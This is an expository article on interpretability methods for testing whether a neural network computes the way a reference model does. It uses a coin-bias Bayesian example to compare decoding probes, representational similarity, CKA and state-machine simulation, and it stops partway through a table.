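# Testing whether a neural network performs the same computation as a reference model

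## What it means for a network to compute as a reference model does

In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, a reference model is an algorithm or ideal agent that solves a task a network has also learned, and whose workings researchers can write down in full. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs are good, but it doesn't prescribe a method for producing them. The network may therefore give the same answers as the reference model but compute them differently, so testing whether it performs the same computation requires examining how it produces its answers.

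Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that a network with memory, trained on a family of related tasks, ends up predicting nearly as well as possible, and that its memory comes to track the summary of the past that an ideal Bayesian learner would keep. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, set out to check this and separated a claim about behaviour from a stronger one about structure. The structural claim matters for forecasting what a network will do on untried inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, tie the value of finding an algorithm in a network to such forecasts. If the network contains a general procedure, and new inputs enter that procedure properly, a researcher can work out the answers in advance.

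Researchers mainly test structural claims by decoding a network's internal states, comparing how those states change from step to step, and intervening on them. The appropriate test depends on what "the same computation" means, and people use that phrase in several ways.

### Networks as state machines

A recurrent neural network reads its input one item at a time and carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Mikulik and colleagues write this as two functions. If xₜ is the input at step t and sₜ₋₁ is the hidden state left over from the step before, then

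yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁) (output rule)

sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁) (update rule)

where yₜ is the output. Once training has ended and the weights no longer change, these two rules and a fixed starting state make the network a state machine. Textbook state machines usually have a short list of states, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. The states of a network are points in a large space (64 dimensions in the smaller networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained, 512 in the larger ones), but the definition carries over. In a network without a running memory, the activations at one layer can serve as the state and the passage to the next layer as the update.

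A network can be compared with an ideal learner because both have the same two parts. The ideal learner keeps a summary of what it has observed, which it revises with each new observation, and computes its prediction from the summary.

### A coin of unknown bias

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ. Before the first flip, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). After each flip, the task is to give the probability that the next one lands heads.

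The ideal learner's belief state is its probability distribution over θ, given the flips so far. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed flips, so with a uniform prior, the density at θ after h heads in n flips is proportional to θʰ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. This is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. As Mikulik and colleagues describe, both parameters start at 1, each head adds 1 to α, each tail adds 1 to β, and the predicted probability of heads is α/(α+β). In terms of h and n, this is (h+1)/(n+2), a formula that Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It is the fraction of heads after adding one head and one tail to the observed counts.

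After heads, tails, heads, the belief state is the curve 12θ²(1−θ). The curve peaks at 2/3, the observed share of heads, but the correct prediction is its mean, so the ideal learner predicts heads with probability 0.6.

The belief state is a whole curve, but the pair (h, n) determines it. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because predictions from it are as good as predictions from the full record. The full record is also a sufficient statistic, but it includes details that don't affect predictions. A minimal sufficient statistic drops all such details, so it merges two histories whenever they lead to the same best predictions for every possible continuation. The sequences heads-tails-heads, tails-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails all give h = 2, n = 3. Over 20 flips there are 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible head counts.

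The current prediction alone is not enough to compute the next one. The prediction is 1/2 both before any flip and after one head and one tail, but a head on the next flip should raise it to 2/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second. The summary therefore has to keep the number of flips, or something that determines it.

Ortega and colleagues draw the minimal machine for this task as a lattice. Each node represents a number of heads and a number of tails, so the paths heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same node. They trained a small network of 20 LSTM cells (a standard kind of recurrent unit) on runs of ten flips, projected its memory onto the two directions in which it varied most, and got a picture that looks much like the lattice. The resemblance suggests that the network computes as the minimal machine does, but the projection can hide information in the other directions, and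 quite different machines could produce the same picture.

### Four machines with the same predictions

Four simple machines make the difficulty concrete. In the table, x is the new flip, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

| Machine | What it stores | What it does with a new flip | How it predicts | State after heads, tails, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting machine | heads h and flips n, both starting at 0 | adds x to h and 1 to n | (h+1)/(n+2) | h = 2, n = 3 |
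| Averaging machine | its prediction p, starting at 1/2, and n, starting at 0 | changes p to p+(x−p)/(n+3), then adds 1 to n | reads off p | p = 0.6, n = 3 |
| Transcript machine | every flip, in order | appends x | adds up the flips to get h, counts them to get n, then computes (h+1)/(n+2) | 1, 0, 1 |
| Unread-count machine | every flip, in order, and a register r | appends x, then overwrites r with a fresh count of the heads in the transcript | as the transcript machine does, ignoring r | 1, 0, 1 and r = 2 |

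The counting machine, the transcript machine and the unread-count machine all finish by computing (2+1)/(3+2) = 0.6. The averaging machine reaches 0.6 by correcting a prediction that starts at 1/2. The first head moves the prediction up by a third of the distance to 1, which gives 2/3. The tail moves it down by a quarter of the distance to 0, which gives 1/2 again. The second head moves it up by a fifth of the distance to 1, which gives 0.6.

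The agreement holds for every other sequence too. If p equals (h+1)/(n+2) before a flip, the averaging machine's update changes it to (h+x+1)/(n+3), which is the counting machine's formula with the new flip included. A researcher cannot tell these four machines apart from their predictions alone, however many are recorded.

That verdict holds for idealised machines, but real ones have limits. A transcript machine with room for ten flips fails at the eleventh, while an averaging machine on ordinary hardware slowly accumulates rounding error. Marr (1982), who worked on human and computer vision, observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Evidence of that sort persuaded him and Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes was not the brain's, though they kept their theory of what the brain computes.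 Behaviour can therefore be evidence about method, but the researcher first has to find the breaking point, and correct predictions don't help locate it.

The transcript machine is less artificial than it looks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that recurrent networks with random, untrained weights do something similar, because their dynamics probably send each input history to its own point in memory space.

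### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose the counting machine is the reference model and the other three are networks we are testing. If someone says that one of them "does the same thing" as the counting machine, they could be making any of four claims, each of which adds something to the one before.

The weakest is that the outputs are the same. All three networks pass.

A stronger claim is that the network's state contains the same information, meaning that some function recovers h and n from it. For the averaging machine, the function is h = p(n+2)−1, which gives 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 in the example. For the transcript machine it is a sum, and for the unread-count machine it can either sum the transcript or read the register. So all three pass again. Any system that keeps its whole input will pass for any reference model, since everything the reference model computes is a function of the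 input. The claim is informative only if the researcher limits how complex the recovering function can be.

To claim that state transitions match, a researcher needs a translation from network states to reference states that gives the same result whether one updates and then translates, or translates and then updates. For example, the transcript 1, 0, 1 translates to h = 2, n = 3. If another head is appended, the new transcript translates to h = 3, n = 4, which is also the state the counting machine moves to from h = 2, n = 3 after a head. When such a translation exists and the outputs also agree, the counting machine simulates the transcript machine, in a sense that Mikulik and colleagues take from theoretical computer science.

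The direction of the translation matters. A translation from the counting machine to the transcript machine would have to map the single state h = 2, n = 3 to three different transcripts, which no function can do. Between the counting machine and the averaging machine, translations exist both ways. Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent only if each simulates the other. By that standard, the counting machine is equivalent to the averaging machine but not to the transcript machine.

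The strongest of the four claims is that the states play the same causal roles. To test it, a researcher changes something in the reference model, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the consequences match. For example, changing the counting machine's h from 2 to 1 after heads, tails, heads lowers its prediction from 0.6 to 0.4. If the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to 0.5, whereas it would have reached 2/3 without the change. Setting the averaging machine's p to 0.4 has the same consequences, as does changing the last entry of the transcript from heads to tails. But setting the unread-count machine's register to 1 doesn't affect its predictions, which are still 0.6 and then 2/3 after a head.

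Yet that register had matched the counting machine's h throughout the three flips, going from 0 to 1, staying at 1, and then going to 2. A researcher who looked only at stored information and transitions would reasonably have taken it for the network's head count. The unread-count machine does have a causal counterpart of h, but it is in the transcript, since the machine responds properly when someone edits the transcript. A causal claim about a network therefore always includes a proposal for where in the network each quantity sits.

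Geiger and colleagues similarly say that an internal state represents a property during a task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. The register fails the second condition because the machine doesn't use the information it carries.

They also give an example that shows how hard the causal standard is to pin down. The input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to determine whether both pairs match or neither does. A stepwise circuit compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. A direct circuit computes its answer from all four objects in a single operation. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use the result. The two circuits give the same output on every input. We can even redescribe the direct circuit in new variables so that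 it matches the stepwise circuit exactly, including its causes and effects. But changing a variable in the new description can mean replacing whole functions in the real circuit.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the direct circuit implements the stepwise algorithm, because the redescription tells a researcher how to manipulate and control the circuit. They concede that many people will strongly disagree. They think the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. The redescription seems sufficient for explaining a single fixed table of inputs and outputs. But predicting how the system will handle new kinds of object requires variables that the system itself uses, so a contrived redescription helps little. This seems right for the coin as well, because a register that the network never reads would not help anyone predict the network's behaviour.

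### Which machines perform the same computation?

The best-known vocabulary for such questions comes from Marr, who proposed that a full understanding of any information-processing device covers three levels. The computational level describes what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm describes the form in which the device holds its inputs and outputs, and the steps that take it from one to the other. The level of implementation describes the physical realisation. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It computes sums because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, and it might do so with Arabic numerals and carrying. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm, though its physical realisation is very different.

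At the computational level, all four coin machines are the same because they all compute the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior. If a reader means only that by "the same computation", this agreement is enough. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues more generally that a system can agree with a formal model because the model correctly states the problem the system is solving, even though the mechanism inside only approximates the model and works quite differently.

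The pairs differ at the level of algorithm. The counting machine and the averaging machine are arguably one computation in two notations, since each state of one converts exactly into a state of the other. Marr might have hesitated to call them the same, because he treated the choice of representation as part of this level. He argued that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes the rest into the background. Powers of ten, for example, are easier to spot in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are easier to spot in binary. Similarly, the counting machine stores the number of heads and must divide to get a prediction, while the averaging machine stores the prediction and must multiply to get the number of heads. Whether this is a difference of algorithm or only of notation depends on whether one cares about which information is easy to read out.

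The transcript machine and the unread-count machine produce their predictions by identical steps, and most people would call them the same computation with an unused part attached to one of them. The counting machine and the transcript machine are harder to classify. Both put a count of heads into the same formula when they predict, but the counting machine keeps a running tally, while the transcript machine starts its sum again at each request and has more to add every time.

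The same ambiguity has come up with trained networks. In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face, so 5 + 7 gives 0 when that number is 12. Nanda and colleagues analyzed networks trained on this task and found that they place the inputs on circles and add their angles, a method later called the clock. Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained with other settings can use a different method, which they called the pizza, that averages the two points on the circle. They also found that both methods can occur within one network. These findings looked like good evidence that networks learn different algorithms for the same task.

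*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that clocks and pizzas are two realisations of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the approximate form, each group of neurons responds to a band of candidate answers that contains the right one, and the groups together single it out. According to the paper's analysis, it is enough for the number of groups to grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number counted in trained networks grew this way.

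McCracken and colleagues do not deny that the circuits differ. They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the waiting nodes in a linked list or in a queue. Their mathematics assumes that each neuron's response is close to a simple wave, and they checked this across architectures, depths and random seeds. The measurements behind the clock and the pizza can still be correct, because McCracken and colleagues are counting algorithms at a coarser level of description. At a fine enough level, Zhong and colleagues are still right that there are two.

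Marr's scheme does not settle what the right grain is, and not everyone accepts the scheme. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other theorists have wanted to split the middle level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it, and that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. One can point to a cash register's procedure and its wires separately, but a network's weights are both. Someone who claims that a network runs the counting machine should therefore say whether a network that ran the averaging machine would also satisfy the claim.

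## The case for decoding the reference model's variables

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, rarely build a belief state into them. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) contrasts this with aerospace and robotics, where engineers routinely calculate beliefs before choosing a control action. In a typical trained agent, the only summary of past observations is the hidden state of a recurrent network. Any belief state it contains is unlabeled, so researchers look for it by training a separate model, called a probe or decoder, to predict a variable of interest from the network's hidden states. They reason that if a simple probe recovers the reference model's variables on new data, the network represents those variables.

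The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could do the counting itself and so succeed even on a transcript machine. A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, so the network must have done any harder computation. If a linear probe can read a variable, the network's next layer could also read it in a single step, because layers mostly begin by taking weighted sums. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, chose linear regression for their probes to be conservative.

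There is also a reason to expect the network to encode the reference model's variables. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) starts from the fact that the best achievable future reward depends on the past only through the belief state. Training shapes the network's update rule so that its hidden state is useful for predicting reward, and one rule that would achieve this perfectly is the ideal agent's rule for revising its belief. Probes offer a way to check whether training finds anything like that rule.

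### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher runs the network on many input sequences and records its hidden state zₜ at every step. The reference model then processes the same sequences, which gives a matching list of its variables bₜ. On one part of the data, the researcher chooses a matrix W and an offset c that make the sum of squared errors ‖Wzₜ + c − bₜ‖² as small as possible. With W and c frozen, the probe makes predictions b̂ₜ = Wzₜ + c on the held-out part, and the usual score is the share of variance explained:

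R² = 1 − Var(b − b̂) / Var(b)

When b is a vector, Var is the average squared distance from the mean. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the mean. A nonlinear probe replaces Wz + c with a small network and keeps the other steps the same.

Suppose a researcher uses a linear probe to decode h, the number of heads, from the coin machines. The probe is exact for the counting machine, which stores h. It is also exact for the transcript machine if that machine keeps its flips in fixed slots with zeros in the empty ones, because h is then the sum of the slots. For the unread-count machine, the probe can add up the transcript, read the register, or mix the two. All of these fit the data equally well, because the register and transcript always agree.

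For the averaging machine, h = p(n+2)−1, which contains a product of p and n that no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. Suppose the coins' biases follow the uniform prior and the data contain equal numbers of states after each of one to ten flips. The best linear probe then has an R² of about 0.93. If the researcher adds p × n to the probe's inputs, the R² is exactly 1. The machine's state therefore fully determines the count, and the linear probe fell short only because the machine holds the count in another form.

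Real recurrent networks may also encode beliefs in another form. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) constructs a linear recurrent filter that exactly reproduces the logits of the belief state when the environment's hidden transitions are deterministic. Logits are numbers that become probabilities when exponentiated and normalised. A linear probe could recover the logits from this filter exactly, but generally not the probabilities. A low probe score is therefore a reason to try other forms of the reference model's variables before concluding that they are absent.

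A high score can also mislead. In the coin example, a probe that reads only n scores 0.33, since longer runs contain more heads, so any network that keeps track of time would score at least that much. A probe can also overfit, because a linear probe with at least as many activations as training examples can usually match any targets on those examples. Testing on held-out data mostly solves this, but *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) cautions that a good held-out score does not by itself rule out a linear map flexible enough to fit any target. That paper shuffles the training labels, so that each activation vector gets some other input's belief, and then refits the probe. If the score stays high, the match between states and beliefs did not produce it. Another common check is to fit the same probe to the network before training.

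### Comparing geometry instead of named variables

A probe for h recovers only h from the network's state. Two other methods compare the whole arrangement of states with the one the reference model predicts.

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis to test models against brain recordings. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it, the method characterises a representation by the distances between the responses to different stimuli. For N inputs, the researcher computes one table of distances from the network's states and another from the reference model's:

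Dᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ and Eᵢⱼ = ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖

The score is the correlation between D and E over all pairs of inputs (other distance measures are possible). The method doesn't match individual activations to variables, so the two systems can have different numbers of dimensions. It can also detect differences that a probe misses. A probe for h is perfect on both the counting machine and the transcript machine, but their distance tables differ. For example, the histories heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the counting machine in the same state, at distance 0, but put the transcript machine in states that are √2 apart.

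Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with dot products instead of distances. Let X hold the network's states, with one row per input and one column per activation, and let Y hold the reference model's variables for the same inputs. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the numerator also measures how well two tables of dot products agree, one listing the dot product of every pair of inputs in X and the other doing the same for Y. CKA is the cosine of the angle between those tables, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives its range as 0 to 1. The general version replaces the dot products with any kernel, meaning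 a suitable function that scores how alike two inputs are. With K and L as the two tables of kernel values,

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (N−1)²

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and H is the matrix that subtracts means.

Rotating the network's states or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change CKA, but stretching a single direction does. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity to stretching by proving that an index that no invertible linear change can alter gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as data points. They also argue that the directions in which activations vary most are meaningful, because these directions look similar in networks trained from different starting weights.

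For reference models, though, sensitivity to scale can be a problem. Over the same one to ten flips, CKA between the counting machine's (h, n) and the averaging machine's (p, n) is about 0.873. A clock that stores only n, and so has no information about the coin's bias, scores about 0.870. The number of flips varies far more than p does, so it dominates the comparison. The linear probe for h separated the two machines clearly, with scores of 0.93 and 0.33.

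CKA also responds to features of a network that have little to do with its task. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA scores between recurrent networks cluster by the type of recurrent unit. In reinforcement learning, *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) uses CKA to compare the layers of several agents with those of a standard value-learning agent, and warns that it can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types. A geometric comparison seems most useful when theory predicts the distances between states, not only which variables the network stores.

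### Agents trained only on reward

Lambrechts and colleagues avoided the choice between linear and nonlinear probes by estimating mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

I(z; b) = E[log₂ (p(z, b) / (p(z) p(b)))]

This measure captures any form of dependence. Calculating it exactly is impractical for hidden states, so a further network was trained to find a lower bound. The agents were five types of recurrent network that learned to predict the total reward following each action, with four training runs per type.

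In one environment, the T-Maze, the agent's first observation shows whether treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent has to walk there and turn the right way. With a corridor of length 50, reward and mutual information rose together during training (a correlation of 0.82), and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The best network reached about 6.5 bits, close to the ceiling of 6.67. The ideal agent is always certain where it is, so the ceiling is the logarithm of the 102 places it could be, 51 in each of two layouts. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because only one bit concerns the treasure and most of the rest reflects how far the agent has walked.

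The other environments are better tests because real uncertainty remains. When the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, the correlation between reward and information was 0.55. Lambrechts and colleagues also used a mountain on which the agent senses only its altitude, with noise, and approximated the ideal belief with a set of sampled positions. The correlation there was 0.59, and it was 0.60 in a harder version where the agent can't sense which way it is facing. The relationship is fairly consistent, though networks that train well might simply encode more information of every kind.

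In a further experiment that bears on that worry, Lambrechts and colleagues added randomly drifting quantities that had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. Over training, the hidden states came to carry more information about the relevant beliefs and less about the irrelevant ones. A network that was only getting better at recording its inputs would have gained information about both. Even so, with four irrelevant quantities in the maze, the network still held more bits about them than about the agent's location, because they varied much more.

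Mutual information counts the belief as present however hard it is to extract, so a transcript machine would get the maximum score. Hennig and colleagues used linear probes, which limit how complex the extraction can be. Their tasks came from experiments on mice. In Task 1, a reward always arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour. In Task 2, the reward is omitted on 10% of trials, so a long wait after an odour becomes evidence that no reward is coming. The ideal observer's belief is a distribution over 25 states, which mark the time since the last event. The networks had 50 recurrent units and learned only to output a single number, an estimate of value, which is the expected future reward with later rewards counting for less.

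| Task | Belief R² before training | Belief R² after training |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (reward always comes) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Task 2 (reward fails to come on 10% of trials) | 0.41 | 0.67 |

These scores are averages over twelve networks per task, on held-out trials. The gain from training is interesting because the training signal doesn't include beliefs, and the target is a single number while a belief consists of 25. But networks with random weights already reached more than half of each final score.

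Activity in a random recurrent network retains traces of recent inputs for a while, and a fitted readout can turn those traces into many different signals. Hennig and colleagues froze random recurrent weights and trained only the output. With a well-chosen scale for the weights, these networks estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear probe could decode beliefs from them too. Trained networks with only 2 units also estimated value accurately, although their states encoded beliefs much less well. Decoding beliefs from a network therefore doesn't show that the network learned them or that the task requires them.

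The way activity changed over time did separate trained from random networks. The ideal belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, because a reward may come up to 14 time steps after an odour, whereas the next odour can come as soon as 10 steps after a reward. Every trained 50-unit network also took longer to settle after an odour. The best of the frozen random networks took around 200 steps to settle after either event. Hennig and colleagues concluded that dynamics may be a more robust sign of a task-specific representation than decoding. Their results support a modest use of probes that treats improvement over an untrained network as the evidence and gives little weight to the raw score.

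### Belief states in transformers

The most striking decoding results come from transformers, the architecture behind large language models, which process a whole sequence in layers and have no recurrent state. Each layer reads from and adds to a vector called the residual stream. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random among a few unobserved conditions and emits a symbol with each move. An ideal predictor holds a belief η, a row of probabilities for the conditions, and revises it after each symbol x:

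η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here the entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from condition i to condition j, and **1** is a column of ones. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief over three conditions is a point in a triangle. For the Mess3 process, the beliefs that the ideal predictor can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle, and the mapped states formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern survived when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The match is strong evidence that the transformer represents these beliefs, because the theory predicted such an unusual shape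 in advance.

Mess3's beliefs are a linear function of its next-symbol probabilities, so a network that represented only its own outputs would also show the fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-symbol prediction. They found the belief geometry in the activations of all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer. They then compared distances, much as in representational similarity analysis. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The regression had already fitted the decoded beliefs to the true ones, which probably explains some of the gap.

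A transformer does not have to store beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention one with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-random-bits task perfectly without a linear belief geometry. The finding that beliefs can be read out linearly is therefore about what training tends to produce, and a failed linear probe would not have shown that the network lacked beliefs.

Later work supports a similar conclusion about which variables to decode. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream of symbols. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs together need only 10. After training, the transformer's activations occupied about 10 dimensions, and linear regression recovered each of the five beliefs. Since joint probabilities are products of the separate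 ones, a linear probe should recover the joint belief imperfectly, as it does h in the averaging machine.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, applied the method to existing language models. They prompted six open models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these themselves, so that the language models' training data was unlikely to include them. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. The probes were very flexible, with 4,096 activations to fit only 1,000 positions in the model used for most of the results, so the controls are especially important. Probes for shuffled and random beliefs scored extremely low. For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the activations also predicted beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities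 did.

In another, less reassuring control, Balcells and colleagues fed the models sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before, then tried to decode the beliefs that the full process would have implied. The scores were surprisingly high in three of the four families. Sequences from the full process scored higher in most cases, and the size of the advantage varied as theory predicts. As with the mouse tasks, the difference from a baseline is more informative than the score itself.

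### Cheap evidence and new hypotheses

Decoding needs only a record of the network's states and a matching record of the reference model's variables, and fitting a linear probe takes a single regression. The researcher doesn't have to rerun or alter the network. This makes decoding usable where intervention is difficult, as in animal brains, where Hennig and colleagues propose using their tools. Cortical activity should take longer to settle after an odour than after a reward if the cortex works like their trained networks, but about equally long after each if it works like a random network with a trained readout. Plots can also suggest what to test. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) plots trained agents' states beside the ideal agent's beliefs for qualitative comparison.

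A fitted linear map also gives directions in activation space, which indicate where the network might represent the belief. Balcells and colleagues used their map to replace the belief component of the activations at the last ten positions with a different belief. The language model's predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implies, whereas inserting a random belief had no such effect. The replacement worked best in the final third of the layers. The belief includes the next-letter probabilities, so the shift might come from that part alone. They leave open whether the rest of the belief influences predictions further ahead.

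## The case for comparing state machines by simulation

A probe takes one recorded state at a time, so it can't show whether a network moves between states as the reference model does. It also translates in only one direction, from the network to the reference model. Simulation compares the whole machines, including their transitions, and researchers can test it in both directions.

### The exact definition

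Let machine N have output rule f and update rule g, and let machine M have output rule F and update rule G. A trace is the sequence of states and inputs that a machine goes through from its starting state. In the definition that Mikulik and colleagues use, M simulates N if some function φ from the states of N to the states of M meets two conditions:

- Transitions: replacing every state s in a trace of N with φ(s) gives a trace of M.
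- Outputs: for every state s of N and every input x, the output of N at (x, s) equals the output of M at (x, φ(s)).

For a single step, the conditions are

φ(g(x, s)) = G(x, φ(s)) (transitions)

f(x, s) = F(x, φ(s)) (outputs)

and φ must also take N's starting state to M's.

Computational equivalence is a strict standard that requires each machine to simulate the other. Translating states from N to M and back maps the starting state to itself and respects every update, so every state N can reach also maps to itself. Equivalent machines therefore have the same reachable states and updates, except that the states may have different names.

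Computer scientists usually define simulation with a relation instead of a function, which is a weaker requirement because one state may have several partners. Under the two-way version, called bisimulation, the counting machine is equivalent to the transcript machine. If we pair each transcript with its counts, the two states stay paired after every new flip and always give the same prediction. Computer scientists designed bisimulation to ignore internal differences that no outside observer could detect, but a researcher studying a network wants to find those differences. Mikulik and colleagues' definition distinguishes the two machines only because it requires a function in each direction.

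### What matching behaviour already guarantees

Suppose the reference model is minimal, as the counting machine is, and a network makes the same predictions on every possible input sequence. Then the reference model simulates the network, whatever the network's internal structure.

This holds because we can map each network state to the reference state that the same history produces. The map is well defined if any two histories that lead to the same network state also lead to the same reference state. They do, because the network makes the same predictions after both histories for any given continuation, and a minimal machine merges histories that have this property. The transitions match because both machines follow the same history, and the outputs match by assumption.

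So in its exact form, the network-to-reference direction adds no evidence beyond perfect behaviour. *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* develops related proofs for animals. For example, it gives conditions under which an ant's ability to tell how far it is from its nest would imply that certain structures exist in its nervous system. Behaviour can show that a system keeps enough information, but not that it keeps nothing more.

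The guarantee is weaker for agents that choose actions. Different observations can lead to the same choices for the rest of an episode, so an agent can play optimally even if its state doesn't determine the reference model's state.

The reference-to-network direction requires a function from counts to network states, which exists only if every history with the same counts leaves the network in the same state. A network can behave correctly without meeting this condition, so testing in this direction can distinguish networks that behave identically.

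### From exact simulation to measured error

Trained networks have continuous states and never match a reference model exactly. Mikulik and colleagues therefore replaced the two conditions with two measured errors.

The comparison began by running both machines on the same inputs. In prediction tasks, this only required showing both the same observations. In two-armed bandit tasks, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs, so its choices affect what it observes. For these tasks, the trained network played, and the ideal agent was given the network's actions and rewards. The maps between the machines were fitted on 500 episodes and tested on another 500.

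The next step reduces the network's state, which has 64 or 512 numbers, to the size of the ideal agent's, which has between 2 and 4. Mikulik and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the network's state varies most, and keep as many of these as the ideal agent's state has numbers. They then whiten both sets of states, rotating and rescaling them until the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In trained networks, the retained directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance.

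They then fit a map φ in each direction, using a small network with three hidden layers. Let uₜ be the processed state of machine N after t inputs, and vₜ the processed state of M after the same inputs. To test whether M simulates N, they choose φ to minimise the state dissimilarity

Dₛ = average of ‖φ(uₜ) − vₜ‖² / d

where d is the number of coordinates, and the average covers all steps and episodes. A map that always guesses the mean scores 1, because the whitened coordinates have a variance of 1. In the network-to-reference direction, Dₛ is thus about 1 minus the R² of a nonlinear probe.

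For the output dissimilarity, they put φ(uₜ) into M, compute M's output, and compare it with N's output from its own state. In prediction tasks the comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions agree:

Dₒ = average of Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y))

Here the sum runs over possible observations y, p is N's prediction, and q is M's prediction from the mapped state. If N gives heads a probability of 0.6 and M gives 0.5, the divergence is about 0.020. Bandits can have several equally good policies, so Mikulik and colleagues compare rewards there instead of action probabilities:

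Dₒ = |average reward from N's choices − average reward from M's choices at φ(uₜ)|

The map supplies only 2 to 4 of the network state's 64 or 512 components, so putting a mapped state into the network also requires values for the rest. Mikulik and colleagues set these to their means over 500 episodes.

### The coin machines

After exactly three coin flips, there are eight possible transcripts but only four possible head counts. All three machines under test map perfectly onto the counting machine, as their matching behaviour guarantees.

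The averaging machine also passes in the other direction. The counting machine's state h = 2, n = 3 maps to p = 0.6, n = 3. After another head, the counting machine moves to h = 3, n = 4, which maps to p = 2/3. The averaging machine's own update also gives p = 2/3. Both dissimilarities are zero in both directions.

For the transcript machine, the best that a map can do with h = 2, n = 3 is to return the average of the three matching transcripts, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Each entry is 1 in two of the transcripts and 0 in the third, so the average squared error per entry is

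(2/3)(1/3)² + (1/3)(2/3)² = 2/9

A larger mapping network or more data would not reduce this error, because the counts don't contain the order of the flips.

The transcript machine still gives the correct output from this averaged transcript, even though no sequence of flips could produce such a transcript. The machine adds up the entries, gets 2, and predicts 0.6. If it first rounded each entry to 0 or 1, it would count three heads and predict 0.8. The output dissimilarity therefore depends partly on how the readout treats states that never occur in normal operation, and a low value doesn't cancel out a high state dissimilarity.

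| Machine | State error when mapped from h = 2, n = 3 | Prediction from the mapped state |
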